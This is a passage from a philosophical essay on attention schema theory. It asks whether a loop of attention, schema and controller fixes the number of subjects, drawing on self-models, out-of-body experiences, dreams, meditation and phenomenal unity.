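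Sorting images is a weak test of Graziano's claim, because the network doesn't have to hold its attention on anything despite distractions. The catch game is closer to what he has in mind, and there the schema mattered most when the agent had trouble seeing where its attention was. Together, the experiments support the claim that a controller needs a schema when its goals require it to know where its attention is and it can't easily find out by looking.

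### Telling a missing schema from a hidden one

A network without a separate schema module could still have a schema. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or one that carries information from step to step, might infer the state of its own attention. It could then hold that estimate in its ordinary activity, without a part designed for the purpose. Brains don't have labelled modules either, so failing to find a separate model of attention in a bird's brain would not show that the bird lacks one.

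Finding information about attention doesn't establish a schema either. In the noisiest version of the catch game, the agent had such information in its square but could play well without it. A researcher has to show that the controller or thought uses that information.

Wentworth's conditions suggest how to look for a schema. Suppose a bird is watching a row of five lights, and a brief flash draws its attention to the fourth. The experimenter removes everything that could reveal where the bird's attention is, and only then signals which light will matter next. A bird that had stored the position of its attention could shift it by the right amount, two places for the second light or three for the first. A bird with only a rule like "if left, push right" would have nothing to apply the rule to. The signal would have to be a sound or a colour that the bird had learned to associate with a position,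 because if the bird could see the signalled light, the light itself could attract its attention.

Failure on such a test would be hard to interpret, since the bird might have a schema that fades quickly or that tracks the strength of its attention rather than its location. A count of zero subjects therefore needs more evidence than a count of one. To justify a count of zero, a researcher would have to explain how the animal controls its attention by rules alone, and then show that those rules account for everything it can do.

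## Does one loop mean one subject?

Suppose a researcher finds exactly one loop in a brain, with one attention process, one schema and one controller. Under the loop rule, that brain has one subject. This conclusion depends on premise 4, which matches each schema in use to exactly one subject. The premise is doubtful because nothing in a loop represents *who* is aware.

### Where the "I" comes from

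In "I am aware of X", the schema supplies only "am aware of", and other models supply the "I" and the "X". Graziano compares very different experiences, such as hearing a bird, thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 and feeling happy. Some concern oneself and others the outside world, but the schema contributes the same thing to all of them. The self, like the bird, is therefore something that the brain can link to the schema or fail to link.

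In S+A+V, the loop contains A but not S, so someone could count every loop in a brain without learning how many selves the brain represents as aware.

Lane (2020), in *Somebody is home*, objects that the theory needs a better account of this self. His title echoes Graziano and colleagues, who wrote that someone is home but is "slightly misled about his or her exact nature". Lane complains that they never explain what it means to be home. He thinks they take their idea of the self from higher-order thought theories, which hold that people are conscious of a state when they have a suitable thought about it, and that such thoughts can misrepresent the self. He prefers a self more basic than any thought about oneself. His evidence includes a study in which patients with disorders of consciousness heard their own names. The change in activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner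 surface of the frontal lobes, helped distinguish minimally conscious patients from unresponsive ones and predict recovery.

Graziano concedes that people must rely on a model of the "I", and that the brain must build many other models of itself. But he leaves these models out of his explanation of awareness, because only attention rises and falls with awareness from moment to moment.

That is a fair defence of a theory of awareness, but it doesn't help with counting. Lane and Graziano may also mean different things by "somebody". In the 2019 paper, "Somebody is home" comes straight after the claim that i-consciousness really exists, so the somebody seems to be the brain's actual attention, and we would count subjects by counting attention processes. Lane is asking about the self that people feel they are, which would mean counting self-models instead. The experiment with names can't decide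 between these methods, since nobody doubted that each patient was one person. And if people can be misled about their own nature, they can presumably also be misled about how many subjects they are.

### When loops and selves don't match

Three imaginary arrangements show how the rules can give different counts of subjects. In the arrangement with two schemas, each schema has its own attention process and controller. Otherwise, each arrangement has one of any component its description doesn't mention.

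| Arrangement | Loop rule | Schema rule | Self-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One schema linked to two self-models | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two schemas linked to one self-model | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One schema read by two reporting systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a hypothetical case, a woman's brain holds two self-models, one of her as Anna, a forty-year-old nurse, and one of her as Beth, a schoolgirl. Both are linked to the same attention schema at the same time. When she attends to an apple, her brain contains the information that Anna is aware of it and the information that Beth is. But Anna can't read while Beth listens to the radio, because there is only one competition for attention, and anything that distracts one distracts the other equally.

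It is hard to believe that there are two subjects here, and the method for counting body schemas helps explain why. The woman with three to five phantom arms had only one body, which her schema misrepresented. Likewise, Anna and Beth are two descriptions of one agent, and at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

A defender of the self-model rule could answer that a subject is something that takes itself to be aware, and that this woman does so twice. But "itself" has to refer to whatever holds the belief, not to the character the belief describes. A man's belief that he is Napoleon doesn't make Napoleon a second subject. The defender could instead count self-models by the agent they describe, which would give a count of one. But the rule would then depend on a separate way of counting agents, and counting loops is an obvious candidate.

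A speaker with two attention schemas and one self-model feels like one person. One loop keeps attention on a page, another follows a voice, and the brain ascribes both to the same "I". This shared "I" is weak evidence that there is only one subject, since two clerks can sign letters with the same firm's name and never speak to each other. The count depends on whether the self-model does more than supply a name. If it also stores the person's goals, and information about the voice changes what the person wants from the page, the two circuits may satisfy enough of the unity conditions to form one loop. If it only supplies the name, the loop rule seems right to count two subjects, and the speaker who insists on being one person is mistaken.

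Contact between schemas alone wouldn't change that answer. In his 2020 commentary *Self-modeling epistemic spaces and the contraction principle*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger points out that separate agents can share, couple and coordinate their attention schemas, and sometimes experience themselves doing so. Two friends watching the same kite may each know that the other is watching it, but they are still two subjects.

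Graziano and colleagues describe a machine of three networks, in which network C talks. Adding a network D that writes gives the machine two reporting systems. If C and D put the same information into different forms, all three rules are clearly right to count one subject, just as a person who nods while saying "yes" is still one person.

The answer is less obvious if each reporter has its own higher cognition. Information loses detail between the schema and speech, and two routes might lose different details. One system might receive only the strength of attention and say "I'm faintly aware of something", while the other might receive only its direction and write "I'm aware of something on the left". If nothing combines the two, each system has its own belief about being aware.

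Whether that makes two subjects depends on what "takes itself to be aware" means. There are two subjects if it means *thinking* one is aware, which in Graziano's vocabulary happens only when higher cognition has the information, and one if it means *intuiting* that one is aware, which happens as soon as a system has the automatic model. The loop rule depends on the second reading, and that reading also avoids excluding animals that have a schema but can't reflect on it. But the theory's explanation of why people *say* they are aware works equally well on either reading.

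### A subject in the wrong place

People rarely notice that their awareness seems to have a location, because it nearly always seems to be inside their own bodies. In an out-of-body experience, the spatial tag that Graziano and Kastner describe is wrong. The electrode that produced one in Blanke's patient was at the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Magnetically disrupting the same region impairs people's ability to imagine a different viewpoint. Experimenters can also shift where healthy people feel they are by giving them conflicting sights and touches in virtual reality.

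Graziano and Kastner go further and argue that awareness itself must be a computed model. They ask why awareness would seem to be located anywhere if it simply arose from the activity of neurons. This is less persuasive, because someone who thinks awareness arises that way could say that the brain computes a location separately and attaches it afterwards. The illusion still shows that the location can be wrong, which is all that matters for counting subjects.

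Suppose a patient in bed feels that she is floating near the ceiling. Her case doesn't yet refute the view that subjects should be counted by their represented locations, because her represented location has moved but there is still only one.

In a commentary published with Graziano and Kastner's paper, Michiel van Elk and Olaf Blanke distinguish where people feel themselves to be from where they seem to perceive the world. The two locations usually coincide, even in out-of-body experiences, but some patients experience them as separate, and researchers have manipulated them independently. If we counted subjects by location, such a patient would be two subjects, one who is in a place and another who perceives from somewhere else. It is much more natural to say that the patient is one person having a strange experience, and the same is true of people who feel that they own two bodies.

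Counting locations can also give too few subjects. In another commentary on the paper, Michael Banissy, Vincent Walsh and Neil Muggleton discuss people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. They suggest that the synaesthete's brain may assign the other person's awareness of the touch to the wrong body. If so, the brain puts two people's awareness in one place.

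The gap between represented and actual subjects is even wider in dreams. Metzinger notes that dreamers experience the other characters as conscious, and usually still do after realizing that they are dreaming. Someone who dreams of having dinner with six guests represents seven conscious individuals, but there is no reason to think that the sleeping brain has seven loops.

Metzinger explains this with his contraction principle. He proposes that consciousness is a property of certain integrated states of the whole brain, but that the brain represents it as a local property of a self or another creature. If he is right, the "I" in "I am aware" is partly a mistake about what is conscious. The dinner party example is a problem for counting represented subjects whether or not he is right.

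### Awareness without a self

Metzinger's main objection to attention schema theory is that people can be aware without a sense of self. Some meditators describe "non-dual" states that have no division between subject and object, no time or place, and no focus of attention. People who take fast-acting psychedelics such as DMT can report a complete loss of self, and some sleepers report bare awareness without a dream. Metzinger says non-dual states immediately falsify the theory because they lack both a self-model and an attention schema.

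If the self-model alone is missing, the theory can explain the state. The brain would have A without S, and Metzinger himself cites a passage in which Graziano describes awareness detached from both its subject and its object. The schema rule would count one subject, and so would the loop rule if the schema still helped with control. The self-model rule would count none, which is hard to accept when someone later describes what the state was like.

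Losing the schema as well would be much worse for the theory, since it couldn't then explain why the meditator reports awareness. Graziano replies to his critics that awareness and attention *should* sometimes diverge, perhaps especially in meditation, under drugs and at the edge of sleep, when the normal mechanism falters. That explains awareness without attention, because a schema can depict attention that isn't there, but it doesn't explain awareness without a schema.

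But it is hard to establish from such reports that the schema has gone. People can say afterwards that they had no feeling of directing their attention, but the process can continue without being felt. A meditator who sits for an hour without following a stray thought may be controlling attention unusually well, so the loop could be running throughout even if nobody is represented as its owner.

Metzinger suggests that the simplest form of consciousness is a model of *tonic alertness*, the capacity to sustain attention. This capacity also depends on control, in this case successful control of arousal over long periods. Nobody has proposed counting subjects by these models, but doing so would probably give one subject per person, however many loops of attention the person had, because human brains mostly wake up as a whole. Dolphins would be harder to count because they can sleep with one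 half of the brain at a time.

### Having experiences together

Many philosophers would settle the number of subjects without mentioning loops or self-models, by asking which experiences occur together. Gottlieb and Fischer describe a man called Carmichael who walks into a jazz club, where he smells cigar smoke and hears a trumpet. There is something it is like for him to have both experiences at once, beyond what each is like alone. Two experiences related in this way are *phenomenally unified*. The principle is:

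*E*₁ and *E*₂ belong to the same subject at a time if and only if they are phenomenally unified at that time.

This rules out both a subject with two separate streams of experience and two subjects who share a single combined experience. "Belong" here means belong directly. An animal that contained two subjects could have the experiences of both in a derivative sense, much as a statue is tall because its marble is tall.

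A loop doesn't guarantee this kind of unity. Suppose Carmichael's attention is 60% on the trumpet and 40% on the smoke. His schema tracks the division and his controller adjusts it. But the schema contains no information about trumpets or smoke, so the loop could work perfectly even if the sound could guide only his speech and the smell only his left hand, much as in a split-brain patient.

In ordinary brains, a single competition probably makes this unlikely, because its winners gain influence over the same decisions. But two contents might gain that influence one after the other and never be available together. Even joint availability wouldn't prove phenomenal unity. Gottlieb and Fischer cite Tim Bayne and David Chalmers for an interpretation of split-brain patients in which experience stays unified although joint access fails.

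Under the principle, there can also be fewer subjects than loops. If two loops fed a single representation of the page and the voice, and the person experienced the page and the voice together, there would be one subject. A loop is therefore neither enough for unified experience nor obviously required for it.

A more basic question is whether attention schema theory can use the principle at all. Graziano and colleagues say that their machine of three networks experiences nothing and only contains information that leads it to think it has experiences. Taken literally, this means there is no *E*₁ or *E*₂ for the principle to relate.

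One way to adapt the principle is to replace experiences with i-consciousness. Graziano and colleagues compare the global workspace to a central soup pot, where information about the apple from the visual system ends up together with information about consciousness from the network that models minds. We could say that two contents belong to one subject when they are in the same workspace. Researchers could look for this physical relation, but we would be counting workspaces, and one workspace could contain the products of several loops. Counting this way would bring us close to the attention rule.

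The alternative is to replace experiences with beliefs about experience, so that two contents belong to one subject when one system takes itself to be aware of both together. Hurley's "just more content" argument seems to threaten this, since representing two things as unified doesn't unify them. Graziano can answer her better than most, because he denies that there is an inner experience whose unity the belief could get wrong. But we would need to know how many systems there are before applying the adapted principle, because it is defined in terms of "one system". If the speaking and writing networks each count as a system, the principle implies that there are two subjects even though there is only one loop.

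### The thinnest meaning of "subject"

The best reply for the loop rule is that a subject is just a system that models its own attention and uses the model to control that attention, so nothing more is needed to make a loop into a subject. On this view, the woman with two self-models is one subject, and so is the patient at the ceiling. The meditator is also one subject as long as the loop keeps running, even if the meditator's brain represents nobody as being there.

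This is less of a trick than it may seem, because Gottlieb and Fischer's mind-first strategy also counts subjects without using phenomenal unity. It even allows for subjects that have mental states but no experiences.

Graziano and colleagues also provide some support. They say that attributing awareness to oneself has more layers than attributing it to others because it is a *closed loop*. A model of someone else's attention helps to predict that person, while a model of one's own attention also helps to control it. They also note that the brain has far richer information about itself than about others. They don't claim that the loop is what makes the attribution about oneself, but a defender can, and the schema would then be about the system it helps to control, whatever name or location that system gives itself.

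The definition has drawbacks. It excludes the distracted reader with an idle schema, who sincerely claims to be aware, and it includes the small agent that plays catch. It also makes "one loop, one subject" true by definition, so the count loses the significance people usually want from it. Gottlieb and Fischer care about the number of subjects partly because an animal with several might deserve more moral consideration than an animal with one. If an octopus had nine loops, it would have nine subjects in this thin sense, but someone deciding how to treat it would still need to know how many of them could suffer.
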